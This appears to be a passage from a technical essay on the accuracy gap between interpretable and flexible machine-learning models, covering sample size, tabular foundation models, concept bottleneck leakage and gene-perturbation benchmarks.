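A learning curve plots a model's error on new cases against the number of training examples. Part of that error is bias, which remains even with unlimited data because the model cannot express the true pattern. Another part is variance, which arises because a different sample of the same size would produce a different model. Simple models tend to have more bias and less variance, so they start with a smaller error than flexible models, but their curves soon flatten while flexible models continue to improve.

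Least-squares regression chooses the parameters that minimise the squared error on the training data. When there are many more rows than parameters, its excess error (the squared error beyond the noise that no model can avoid) is roughly

$$\text{excess error} = B^2 + \sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n}$$

where B² is the squared bias, σ² the noise variance, p the number of parameters and n the number of rows. Each extra parameter adds σ²/n, because the regression has to estimate it from noisy data.

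For example, a simple model might have 10 parameters and a squared bias of 0.05, while a flexible model has 210 parameters (such as 20 columns and all 190 of their pairs) and no bias. If the noise variance is 1, their error curves cross where 0.05 + 10/n = 210/n, which gives n = 4,000.

| Rows | Simple model, σ² = 1 | Flexible model, σ² = 1 | Simple model, σ² = 2 | Flexible model, σ² = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
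| 1,000 | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.070 | 0.420 |
| 4,000 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.105 |
| 8,000 | 0.051 | 0.026 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 100,000 | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.050 | 0.004 |

Doubling the noise variance moves the crossing point to 8,000 rows. In general, the curves cross at

$$n^* = \frac{\sigma^2\,(p_{\text{flexible}} - p_{\text{simple}})}{B^2}$$

so noise and sample size act together. A table of 5,000 rows may be large enough for the flexible model to win if the outcome is fairly predictable, and too small if it is not.

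*LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of real learning curves, includes some where performance gets worse as data are added and many that cross. The usual formulas fit the irregular curves poorly, so a ranking of models at 1,000 rows is an unreliable guide to their ranking at 10,000.

### How many patients does a flexible model need?

Medical statisticians often measure sample size in events per variable, the number of events for each candidate predictor. With ten candidate predictors and an outcome that affects 8% of patients, 20 events per variable requires 2,500 patients, and 200 requires 25,000.

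In *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014) compared five methods on larger and larger samples. They took three groups of patients with cancer or head injuries, enlarged each group by copying its records, and simulated new outcomes. They considered a method's sample large enough once its AUC on the training data was less than 0.01 above its AUC on new cases. Logistic regression generally needed 20 to 50 events per variable. Random forests, neural networks and support vector machines often didn't meet this threshold even with more than 200, so van der Ploeg and colleagues concluded that flexible methods may need over ten times as many events per variable.

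That test penalizes random forests because they can fit their training cases almost perfectly even when they predict new cases well. In the same simulations, random forests and logistic regression had similar AUCs on new cases. The tenfold figure is therefore better evidence that a forest's training score is misleading than that its predictions are poor. Single CART trees predicted poorly throughout, so a readable model does not necessarily do well with limited data.

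Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques*, measured errors in predicted risk directly. They used records of 217,216 British patients admitted with acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart), 6.3% of whom died in hospital. A second group was 54,081 patients with heart failure, 11.3% of whom died within 30 days.

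For each simulation, they fitted a model to a whole group, treated its predicted risks as the truth, and used those risks to randomly simulate which patients died. They then trained each method on a sample of patients and compared its predictions with the true risks of the remaining patients. They repeated this 1,000 times for each setting.

The sample sizes came from a published formula for logistic regression that estimates how many patients are needed to keep the average error in predicted risk below a target. For the coronary patients, with ten predictors, the formula gives 1,182 patients for a target of two percentage points and 4,225 for a target of one point.

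Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues generated the true risks in six ways. Two were forms of logistic regression, one with straight-line effects and one with curved effects. Three were tree ensembles: boosted trees, random forests, and bagging, which averages trees trained on resampled data. The sixth was a "neutral" mechanism that matched none of the methods tested.

Among the coronary patients, boosted trees needed more data than the formula recommends, even when boosted trees had generated the risks. With 1,182 patients, the median error was 2.37 points for boosted trees and 2.38 for logistic regression. Boosted trees met the two-point target with 2,005 patients but needed about 15,100 to meet a one-point target, 3.5 times the recommended number. Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues summarise the requirement as two to three times the recommended sample.

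Random forests missed the two-point target even with more than 12 times the recommended sample. When a forest had generated the risks, a forest trained on 15,105 patients still had an error of 5.2 points. Part of the error may come from the software, which calculated a patient's risk as the share of trees that voted for death. With so few deaths in the data, most of these risks were exactly zero. A forest can still rank patients fairly well, so the result applies more to estimates of risk than to AUC.

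The neutral mechanism is closest to ordinary practice, where nobody knows the true pattern. It split each continuous predictor into five categories and included every pairwise interaction, for 320 parameters in total. The table gives the median error in percentage points.

| Patients in the training sample | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,182 | 2.83 | 3.06 | 3.47 |
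| 2,005 | 2.63 | 2.79 | 3.30 |
| 4,225 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 3.14 |
| 8,138 | 2.39 | 2.28 | 3.10 |
| 15,105 | 2.35 | 2.15 | 3.16 |

Logistic regression and boosted trees tie at 4,225 patients. After that, logistic regression barely improves, because most of its remaining error is bias from the interactions it leaves out. Boosted trees keep improving, but lead by only 0.2 points at 15,105 patients. According to the paper's abstract, both methods reached the two-point target with a 12-fold increase in sample size, but their median errors of 2.35 and 2.15 points were slightly above it.

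In the heart-failure group, the choice of readable model mattered more than the choice between a readable model and an opaque one. When the true effects were curved, logistic regression with straight-line effects had an error of 4.29 points with 2,922 patients and 4.04 with 10,448. Replacing the lines with curves, which turns it into an additive model with 44 parameters, cut these errors to 2.79 and 1.45. Boosted trees fell in between at both sizes, with errors of 3.57 and 3.32.

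More data can also narrow a gap. When boosted trees generated the heart-failure risks, the additive model trailed them by 0.77 points with 2,922 patients and by 0.30 points with 10,448. The additive model had 44 parameters, so its variance could fall a good deal as the sample grew.

These results come from data on two groups of heart patients, with few predictors, all strongly related to the outcome. The researchers chose each method's settings in advance, using ten simulated datasets per scenario, so more careful tuning might have helped the tree ensembles.

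### What pre-training changes

All the methods in these simulations learned only from the patients in the sample. A flexible model needs fewer rows if it also has reliable information from elsewhere, and we can use the least-squares example to work out how many fewer.

Suppose the simple model's squared bias of 0.05 comes from 200 small effects that only the flexible model includes, with an average squared size of 0.00025 each. An analyst who knew this in advance could shrink the 200 estimates towards zero by the right amount, a method called ridge regression. The flexible model's excess error would then be

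$$\frac{10\,\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{0.05}{1 + 0.00025\,n/\sigma^2}$$

With 1,000 rows and a noise variance of 1, this is 0.050, compared with 0.060 for the simple model and 0.210 for the flexible model without shrinkage. The second term is always below 0.05, so with shrinkage the flexible model is more accurate at every sample size and there is no longer a crossing point.

Statisticians call such advance information a prior, and a bad prior can cancel the benefit. If the analyst expected the effects to be ten times their actual size, the shrinkage would be too weak, and the error with 1,000 rows would be about 0.195.

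Analysts rarely have such precise information about a new table. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* describes TabPFN, a network trained instead on artificial tables. To make a table, a program draws a random causal graph, a set of variables in which some influence others. It then passes random numbers along the graph's links. Each link transforms the numbers, for example with a small neural network or a decision tree, and adds noise. Finally, the program picks some variables as features and one as the outcome.

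The developers generated around 100 million such tables. They hid the outcome in some rows of each one and trained the network to predict the hidden values from the rest of the table. To use TabPFN on a real table, an analyst gives it the labelled rows and the new cases together, and it predicts the missing outcomes in a single pass without changing its parameters.

Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, explain why this works as a prior. With enough artificial tables and a large enough network, the predictions would approach

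$$p(y_* \mid x_*, D)$$

which is the probability of each outcome y\* for a new case with features x\*, given the labelled rows D. This probability averages over all the mechanisms that could have generated the table. A mechanism counts for more if it was common among the artificial tables and if it fits the labelled rows well. With 50 rows, many mechanisms fit and the prior has a large influence. With 50,000 rows, the data largely decide. The predictions are only as good as the match between the artificial tables and the real one, and Baesens and colleagues warn that loans may differ from both. Lenders often recover either almost all of a defaulted loan or almost none of it, for instance, which is an unusual pattern for an outcome.

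### Foundation models on small and large tables

In the original TabPFN experiments, on tables of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN trained on half the rows was as accurate as the boosted-tree program CatBoost trained on all of them with its default settings. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (2026) tested models on as few as 50 rows and scored the whole range of outcomes each model predicted. A foundation model did best on 32 of 39 datasets, but a form of ridge regression had the third-best average rank, ahead of one of the three foundation models.

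Baesens and colleagues provide the most direct comparison with interpretable models at different sample sizes. They cut large credit datasets down in small steps and tested TabPFN-3 (a 2026 version), CatBoost, and either logistic or linear regression at each size. On nine loan-default datasets, with 750 rows, TabPFN-3 had an AUC of 0.700, CatBoost 0.677 and logistic regression 0.673. With 30,000 rows, TabPFN-3 reached 0.763 and CatBoost 0.754, so TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost shrank from 0.023 to 0.009.

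The difference was larger on four datasets about how much money lenders lose after a default. With 130 rows, TabPFN-3 had an R-squared of 0.449 and linear regression had 0.169, a gap of 0.28. Linear regression's best score at any size was about 0.44, roughly what TabPFN-3 scored with 130 rows. With 4,600 rows, TabPFN-3 scored 0.576. Assuming that linear regression did best with the most data, the gap had narrowed to about 0.13. The flexible model therefore had its largest advantage when data were scarcest, which is the reverse of the classical pattern.

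Some of that early advantage probably comes from a weak baseline. The researchers set aside part of each sample for testing, which left about 100 rows or fewer for training, and one of the datasets had 52 columns. Ordinary linear regression performs very badly with so few rows for that many columns, and an analyst would normally use ridge regression or select a few columns. The experiment didn't include an additive model either.

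In *TabBioMed*, Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues (2026) show that the gap can depend heavily on how a linear model is fitted. They compared 21 models on 94 biomedical datasets, some with tens of thousands of columns, and normalised the scores on each dataset from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A plain linear model averaged 0.538, ridge regression 0.760, and lasso, which sets many weights to exactly zero, 0.758. The highest average was 0.865, for a foundation model called TabDPT. All three linear methods produce models of the same form, but a study that tested only the plain one would have reported a far larger gap. The plain model was also the only one of the three that was not tuned. The ten models with the best average ranks did not differ significantly, and none of them is interpretable.

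A table can have many rows and still contain little information if the outcome is rare. Baesens and colleagues tested this by removing defaults from six large datasets until only 0.25% of the loans were defaults. CatBoost's AUC fell from 0.770 to 0.683, below logistic regression's 0.689, as the classical account predicts for a flexible model with few events. TabPFN-3 stayed ahead of both at 0.718, but its lead over logistic regression shrank from 0.067 to 0.029.

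TabPFN-3 also underestimated the default rate on all 14 datasets in the main default benchmark, by an average of 1.4 percentage points, while logistic regression was off by less than 0.1. Baesens and colleagues list TabPFN-3's training on artificial tables as one possible cause. A bank could ignore this error if it only ranks applicants, but would have to correct it before using the predictions to set aside money for expected losses.

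Foundation models now also handle larger tables, where a prior should matter less. The first TabPFN handled about 1,000 rows and the second 10,000. Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, reports in *TabPFN-3* (2026) that the new version handles a million rows with up to 200 features. On 13 datasets that the company selected, with 100,000 to a million rows, TabPFN-3 beat boosted trees tuned for eight hours. *TabICLv2* (2026) reports that its foundation model matched a version of TabPFN-2.5 below 10,000 rows and was clearly better above that. We can infer little about interpretable models from these comparisons, since Prior Labs compared its model on large tables mainly with boosted trees and TabICLv2.

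### When more rows widen the gap

More rows reduce variance, which helps the flexible model most, but they widen the gap only if the flexible model can learn something the simple one misses. When logistic regression generated the coronary patients' risks, its error fell from 1.56 points to 0.41 as the sample grew from 1,182 to 15,105. The error of boosted trees fell from 2.81 to 1.76 but stayed higher than that of logistic regression. The same reasoning is consistent with the image experiments described earlier, in which convolutional networks gained a lead on digits as the training set grew, but not on brain scans.

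Extra rows can also support a more detailed interpretable model. In the least-squares example, a new term improves predictions if it removes more squared bias than the σ²/n it adds in variance. With a noise variance of 1, the term must remove more than 0.001 if there are 1,000 rows, but only more than 0.00001 if there are 100,000. More rows can therefore justify adding more curves and pairwise terms to an additive model, until it becomes too long to read. After that, extra rows mainly benefit opaque models.

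How soon this happens depends on whether the missing pattern consists of a few large effects or many small ones. If five pairs of features accounted for all of the simple model's squared bias of 0.05, each would remove 0.01 and be worth adding with as few as 100 rows. With all five added, the model would have 15 parameters and no bias. Its excess error with 4,000 rows would be about 0.004, against 0.053 for both original models. In practice, an analyst would need more rows to find the right five pairs. If the same bias came from 200 equally important pairs, each would be worth adding only above 4,000 rows, and a person would have to read 200 heatmaps to follow the model.

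## Why is the cost usually larger for images, text and other raw data?

A table with 200 equally important interactions between features already needs more heatmaps than a person can follow. A photograph has far more interactions, because a pixel means almost nothing without its neighbours. An interpretable model for raw data therefore relies partly on a network that nobody can interpret. How much accuracy it loses depends on how strictly the interpretable part limits the information that network can pass on.

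### Why a short rule over pixels fails

Suppose a model has to sort 10 by 10 images of black and white pixels into two groups. In one group, three black pixels form a horizontal bar somewhere on the grid. In the other, the three black pixels lie apart. If each pixel is black equally often in both groups, no single pixel predicts the group, so every curve in an additive model is flat and the model can only guess. A rule list could have one rule for each possible position of the bar, but that would take eight rules for each of the ten rows, or 80 in all. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image networks, the list would need 49,728 rules, and it would still recognise only bars of that length and angle.

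A convolutional network learns one small detector for a bar and applies it at every position. Its next layer detects arrangements of bars, such as corners, and later layers detect arrangements of those, such as a beak. Arrangement also matters in text. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a model that adds up one weight per word gives both sentences the same score.

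In a table, well-chosen columns already provide many of the useful features. With raw data, a model has to learn these features during training, and the learned features have no names. Researchers have tried to make them readable mainly by linking them to named concepts or stored examples.

### Predicting through named concepts

Koh and colleagues proposed the concept bottleneck in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). The standard test is CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. A network turns each photograph into internal features and then into 112 scores between 0 and 1, one for each concept, such as "has a curved beak". The last layer receives only those scores. For each species, it multiplies every score by a weight and adds the results, and the model predicts the species with the highest total. A person can follow this last layer's calculation, but not the network's before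 it.

Training has to balance two losses. *Concept frustration* (2026) gives the usual combination:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(y,\hat y) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}(c,\hat c)$$

The task loss measures mistakes about the species, and the concept loss, weighted by λ, measures mistakes about the concepts. At λ = 0, the scores can hold anything that helps identify the bird, so their names mean nothing. A larger λ keeps the scores close to the concept labels but leaves less freedom to reduce mistakes about the species. Some teams avoid this compromise by training the concept part and the last layer separately.

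The design also lets a person correct a concept. *Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a crested auklet, a seabird that the model mistook for a rhinoceros auklet after wrongly detecting a black eye and a black bill. When a user replied that the eye was white and the bill orange-red, the model changed its answer to crested auklet. In an ordinary bottleneck, the user would overwrite the two concept scores and the last layer would recompute its totals.

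He et al. also found that the original bottleneck design was less accurate than an ordinary network. On CUB, a set of bird photographs, it was right 75.2% of the time and the ordinary network 82.5%, a gap of about seven points. On AwA2, a set of animal photographs, the gap was three points (92.3% against 95.3%). Their own model passes the detected concepts to a language model with 70 billion parameters, which chooses the species. It scored 81.5% on CUB, one point below the ordinary network, and 96.4% on AwA2, about one point above it. This version is more accurate than the original design, but it loses the readable last layer, because nobody can follow the calculations of a language model that large.

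Newer bottlenecks with a readable last layer have also narrowed the gap. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) look for concepts that an ordinary trained network has already learned. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits the trained network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A language model names each feature from example images and labels about 1,000 images for that feature. A new layer then learns to predict those labels.

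To keep explanations short, De Santis and colleagues adjusted the last layer until about five concepts accounted for 95% of a decision. At that limit, the bottleneck was less accurate than the ordinary network by 3.0 points on CUB, 4.0 on ImageNet (photographs of a thousand kinds of object) and 6.6 on skin lesions. An earlier method lost 14 points on ImageNet at the same limit. The bottleneck lost less accuracy when explanations could be longer. Its average loss over limits from five to 30 concepts was 2.5 points on CUB, 2.5 on ImageNet and 3.9 on skin lesions. Allowing about 30 concepts does not reliably remove the gap, since *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) reports that the ordinary model was still the most accurate on every dataset.

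The smallest recent accuracy gap is in *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026), whose bottlenecks were on average only 0.4 points less accurate than an opaque classifier over six image datasets. They used 145 concepts on average, which is a lot to read, although a single photograph can need far fewer. In two easy examples, the model was over 90% confident of a gorilla after two concepts and of a boxer dog after three. On two text datasets, about 100 concepts were enough to come within 0.2 points of the opaque classifier. However, the opaque classifier was a small network that used the same frozen features as the bottleneck, so these results show only that little accuracy was lost in going from features to concepts. The gap to the best available model could be larger. Stammer and colleagues also warn that their method selects concepts based on agreement with the opaque classifier,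 so it reproduces any shortcut that the classifier takes.

### Comparing a photograph with stored parts

A prototype network explains its decisions by how closely parts of an image resemble stored prototypes. It divides a photograph into patches, describes each patch by a list of features, and compares these lists with the prototypes. Each prototype's score is its best match anywhere in the picture, and a weighted sum of the scores determines the class. To show users what a prototype stands for, developers display the parts of training images closest to it. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) gives the example of a prototype that matches the red shoulder of the red-winged blackbird.

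A user can check the few prototype matches behind one decision, but the whole model may be too large to read. With ten prototypes per class, as in *ProtoMask* (2025), a network for 200 bird species has 2,000 prototypes. Prototypes also have no names, and He and colleagues note that users can't correct them the way they can correct a concept.

It is uncertain how much accuracy prototype networks lose. *Geodesic Prototype Matching via Diffusion Maps for Interpretable Fine-Grained Recognition* (2025) reports 87.8% on CUB, a set of bird photographs, and 88.9% on a set of car photographs, both with a ResNet-50, a common image network. Both scores beat those of earlier prototype networks, and the CUB score is also higher than the 82.5% of He and colleagues' ordinary network. But the bird version had already trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs, which probably explains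 much of its lead. Measuring the gap would require comparing it with an ordinary ResNet-50 that had the same earlier training.

High accuracy also doesn't guarantee that the prototypes are meaningful. *OPAL* (2026) describes two checks: whether a prototype lands on the same body part in different photographs, and whether it stays there after a small change to the image. Removing two components of the network barely affected its accuracy but made it much worse on both checks.

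### Information hidden in the scores

A concept bottleneck can appear to lose no accuracy because its scores contain information beyond the concepts they are named after, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose there are four equally common species, and only A and B have yellow throats. Knowing whether the throat is yellow narrows the choice to two species. But a network might score "yellow throat" as 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.1 for D. A person would read these scores as a confident yes for A and B and a confident no for C and D, while the last layer can use the exact values to identify all four species.

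Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, measure the leakage of a concept as

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c; y) - I(c; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the species, I(c; y) is how much the true concept reduces it, and I(ĉ; y) is how much the predicted score reduces it. In the example, these are 2 bits, 1 bit and 2 bits, so the leakage is 0.5. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would reduce the leakage to zero. But low leakage doesn't prove that the bottleneck works. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found almost no leakage in one design because it predicts the label directly from the image and hardly needs its concepts.

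A concept bottleneck can work as well with meaningless concepts as with real ones. De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts in an existing bottleneck with random words, and it still came close to the ordinary network's accuracy on CUB with only one or two words per decision. The method had assigned each word to particular bird species and marked it as present only in photographs of those species, so learning the word was almost the same as learning the species. When the researchers labelled every concept across all the photographs, accuracy fell substantially with both random and real concepts.

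*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how random concepts can preserve accuracy. Suppose the network describes a photograph with two internal features, a and b, and two random "concepts" have the scores 2a + b and a − b. If the scores are 7 and 2, a must be 3 and b must be 1, so the last layer can recover both features from the scores. Larger networks need more random scores, but fewer than one per feature if the features overlap. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, several bottlenecks with named concepts were only marginally more accurate than bottlenecks with the same number of random scores.

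Schmalwasser and colleagues tested whether models' concept scores matched the concepts' names. They used artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes, for which they knew the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes. With a last layer trained in the usual way, every bottleneck model was at least 99% accurate. They then replaced that layer with the correct rule, which should not reduce accuracy if the concept scores are correct. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the network had learned its concepts from the same kind of picture. It fell to 21% when the concepts came from pictures that looked different, and to 4% when an object-detection program had supplied the concept labels, close to the roughly 3% expected from guessing. With a quarter of the concept labels flipped at random, the correct rule still scored 98%, but the detector's errors were consistent, so they didn't average out.

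### The cost without leakage

Alshami and colleagues compared "soft" bottlenecks, whose last layer receives richer values such as exact scores, with "hard" ones, whose last layer receives only a yes or no for each concept. All the models used a ResNet-50, and the hard bottlenecks had almost no leakage.

| Dataset | Hard bottlenecks | Soft bottlenecks | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
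| Pascal-Part (objects with labelled parts) | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet (objects with labelled parts) | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes. A classifier given the true concepts was right 12% of the time, so most of the soft bottlenecks' 71–75% accuracy must have come from information that the concepts do not contain. The hard bottlenecks failed mainly because the concept list was inadequate, and a better list might recover much of the loss. Hard bottlenecks are also more difficult to train, which may explain why three of them varied by 18 points on Pascal-Part.

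On CUB, the hard bottlenecks matched the ordinary network, but that result is hard to trust because of how the concepts were labelled. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) explains that Koh and colleagues set each label by majority vote within a species. Every photograph of a species therefore has the same 112 labels, even if the bird's legs are out of view. A network can recognise the species by any means and then output that species' labels, and rounding the scores to yes or no doesn't prevent this. The species-level labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time, yet bottlenecks typically match the species-level labels about 95% of the time, which they can do only by predicting concepts that the photograph doesn't show.

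To estimate how much the concepts alone reveal about the species, Saralajew and colleagues gave several classifiers the annotations of each photograph. The best one identified the species 37.5% of the time. A model could exceed this figure, because a single online worker annotated each photograph, and an image shows degrees of evidence that a yes-or-no label misses.

They also limited each concept score to a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so that a score for "curved beak" could not depend on the whole bird. The species accuracy they could recover from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Some of that drop comes from losing legitimate evidence, such as overall shape, which a small patch cannot contain. Even so, a bottleneck that used only its concepts might be about 30 points less accurate on CUB than an ordinary network, whereas De Santis and colleagues measured a gap of three points.

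Leakage also makes human corrections unreliable. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept referred to and checked whether the concept's score fell. In one popular design, which stores several numbers for each concept, the score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the blurring changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. A person who looked at a bird's beak and corrected the beak score would therefore be changing a number that had little to do with the beak. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that supplying the true value of every concept sharply reduced the accuracy of one well-known bottleneck.

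Some researchers defend leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that forcing a model to use only its bottleneck can greatly reduce its accuracy, and Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage may be necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. Allowing leakage can be sensible for someone who wants an accurate classifier with a partial explanation. But the extra accuracy comes from the opaque part of the model, so it should not count as the accuracy of an interpretable model.

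### Gene experiments in which simple models win

Deep networks do not always have an advantage on large, complicated measurements. In a gene-perturbation experiment, biologists raise or lower a gene's activity in living cells and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Several groups have trained foundation models on millions of cells, partly to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run.

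Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep models. In one test, the models trained on the effects of activating 100 single genes and 62 pairs, and then had to predict the effects of 62 other pairs. The additive baseline used no results from pairs at all:

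$$\hat y_{AB} = y_A + y_B - y_0$$

Here each y lists the activity of the measured genes on a logarithmic scale, and y₀ describes untreated cells. If activating gene A raises a third gene's activity by 1.0 and activating gene B raises it by 0.5, the baseline predicts a rise of 1.5 for activating both. This sum is easy to follow, and all seven deep models had substantially larger errors than the baseline.

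Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested predictions for single genes that were not perturbed in the training data. No deep model consistently beat a linear model, or even the average of the training results. The researchers asked the developers of the deep models to check the code, which makes misuse of the models a less likely explanation. However, three of the foundation models were not designed for this task, and all the data came from cancer cell lines.

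Researchers have since disputed whether the usual metrics are fair. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) found that the training average beat two leading deep models at predicting changes across all genes (*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*). On the 20 genes that changed most, the differences were not statistically significant. The average does well because most perturbations have similar effects. But it gives the same prediction for every perturbation, so it scores exactly at chance on a test of whether a prediction is closer to the effects of the right perturbation than to those of the others.

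Suppose every perturbation raises a gene's activity by 1.0, plus or minus 0.2 depending on the perturbation. Always predicting 1.0 gives an error of 0.2. A model that estimates each perturbation's difference from 1.0 with a typical error of 0.3 scores worse, even though its predictions help to tell perturbations apart and a constant prediction can't. *Diversity by Design* (2025) warns that metrics which reward such averages can promote uninformative models. *Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (2026) makes a similar point about scores pooled over all genes, which can mostly reflect how often each gene responds to any perturbation.

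Better metrics may change how the simplest baselines rank, but they have not yet shown that deep models predict these effects well. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) found that all the models reproduced overall gene activity, but the changes they predicted correlated only modestly with the real ones. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), a linear baseline beat every deep variant at predicting changes.

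For pairs of genes, the simplest explanation is that there are few interactions for a complex model to find. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues detected interactions in 5,035 of 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, or about 4%, so adding the two genes' separate effects is nearly right in almost every case. None of the deep models detected the existing interactions better than a baseline that always predicts no change.

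For genes that nobody has perturbed before, the shortage of distinct perturbations seems more important. The foundation models were trained on millions of cells, but thousands of cells with the same perturbation provide little information about the effects of a different one. Pre-training on general cell data helped only slightly. Only a linear model trained on a separate perturbation dataset consistently beat all the other methods.

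*The Delta Gap* gives some evidence that useful patterns remain undiscovered. Predicting each new perturbation's effects from the most similar known perturbations gave a correlation of 0.211 with the real changes. Using the real changes to choose the similar perturbations raised the correlation to 0.592. This figure is too optimistic as a target, because choosing this way also picks up chance matches.

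Noise probably also contributes. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues, 2026) describes single-cell data as very noisy and sparse, partly because the measurements miss many molecules. But noise is unlikely to be the main reason, because the 2025 benchmark compared averages over many cells, which removes much of it.

A deep model's lead can come from something simple enough to estimate without a neural network. In the related task of predicting how an unseen cell type responds to a known treatment, a deep model called scGen had beaten a linear baseline that assumed the same response in every cell type. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, traced scGen's advantage to how strongly each cell type responds and which genes the response affects.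 They estimated both with explicit formulas and significantly outperformed scGen on eight of nine metrics across four datasets.

### What the data type stands for

Data type predicts the accuracy gap largely because raw data tends to have several other properties that each favour a deep network. Photographs usually have all of them. The object in a typical photograph is clearly visible, so outcome noise is low. Recognising it depends on interactions among thousands of pixels, and nobody has defined useful columns in advance. There are also many examples to learn from, such as the 1.3 million training images in ImageNet.

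The accuracy gap can shrink or vanish when some of these properties are missing. Linear models matched deep networks on several tasks that used brain images. Gene-perturbation data contain thousands of readings per cell but few distinct perturbations and few interactions. Conversely, the gap can be wide for tables of instrument-like measurements, as it is for the Higgs data.

The bottleneck results fit this account too. Once a network has turned pixels into useful features, predicting the class from them is much like predicting from a table, and Stammer and colleagues' readable last layer lost only 0.4 points. Most of the difficulty is in producing the features, where large losses appear as soon as researchers require each feature to represent the concept it is named after.

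Most of this evidence compares datasets that differ in several ways at once, so it can't show how much each property contributes. In the main exception, Schulz and colleagues added noise to the same images of digits until the gap disappeared. A similar experiment that varied only the number of interactions or the quality of the features would show whether data type has any effect of its own.

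## Can the gap be predicted before the models are built?

Noise, interactions, sample size and data type help explain an accuracy gap once someone has measured it. Predicting a gap is harder, because an analyst with a new table knows how many rows it has but not how noisy the outcome is or how many interactions matter. Researchers have tried to estimate such properties with quick calculations on the data. These calculations predict fairly well how interpretable models compare with one another on numerical outcomes, but poorly on yes-or-no outcomes. An analyst can usually learn more by fitting a few models that train quickly.

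### Describing a dataset with a few numbers

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues tested nine interpretable methods on 137 datasets with numerical outcomes and seven on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The methods included linear models, decision trees, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. The researchers also measured a set of properties for each dataset.

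| Property | Measure | Outcome type |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Number of rows and number of columns | Both |
| Sparsity | Columns (or principal components) per row | Both |
| Strongest feature | Highest correlation between one feature and the outcome | Numerical |
| Linearity | Average error of a linear regression | Numerical |
| Smoothness | Squared error when each case's nearest neighbour serves as the prediction | Numerical |
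| Separation | How well the best single feature separates the two classes | Yes-or-no |
| Class overlap | Share of cases whose nearest neighbour is in the other class, and the mix of classes among the five nearest | Yes-or-no |
| Class balance | How evenly the cases divide between the classes | Yes-or-no |

For numerical outcomes, the explainable boosting machine ranked first, and symbolic regression was close behind. Linear models did worst on datasets that a straight line fitted badly. When one feature was strongly correlated with the outcome, all the methods scored about the same.

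The researchers then trained a random forest to predict the difference in R-squared between two methods from the dataset measures alone. On datasets it had not been trained on, it beat a constant guess for almost every pair of methods, except very similar pairs such as two linear models. It also predicted each dataset's difficulty, defined as the average score of all the methods, with an R-squared of 0.64. Its predictions of the differences were less reliable when the test cases came from a range of outcomes missing from the training data.

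The same approach failed for yes-or-no outcomes. The random forest rarely beat a constant guess about which method would do better, and its R-squared for difficulty was only 0.28. The researchers also grouped datasets by how well each method did on them and scored the grouping, with values near 1 meaning distinct groups and values near 0 meaning overlapping ones. The score was 0.54 for numerical outcomes and 0.22 for yes-or-no outcomes.

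Billa and colleagues suggest that classification depends on details of where the classes overlap, which broad measures don't capture. Part of the explanation may be that most of the classifiers scored so similarly that there was little difference to predict, and that the random forest had fewer datasets to learn from. A model with the wrong shape can also still give the right yes-or-no answer, as in the earlier example of the two smoke detectors.

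Even the successful predictions for numerical outcomes relied partly on building models first. Two of the three most useful measures were the errors of a linear regression and of a nearest-neighbour prediction, and both methods were among the nine tested. More importantly, the study compared interpretable methods only with one another, so it did not measure the gap to deep models. If all nine do badly on a dataset, the data could be too noisy for any model to predict well, or a deep network could still do well on it.

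### Why the noise measure separated the methods so little

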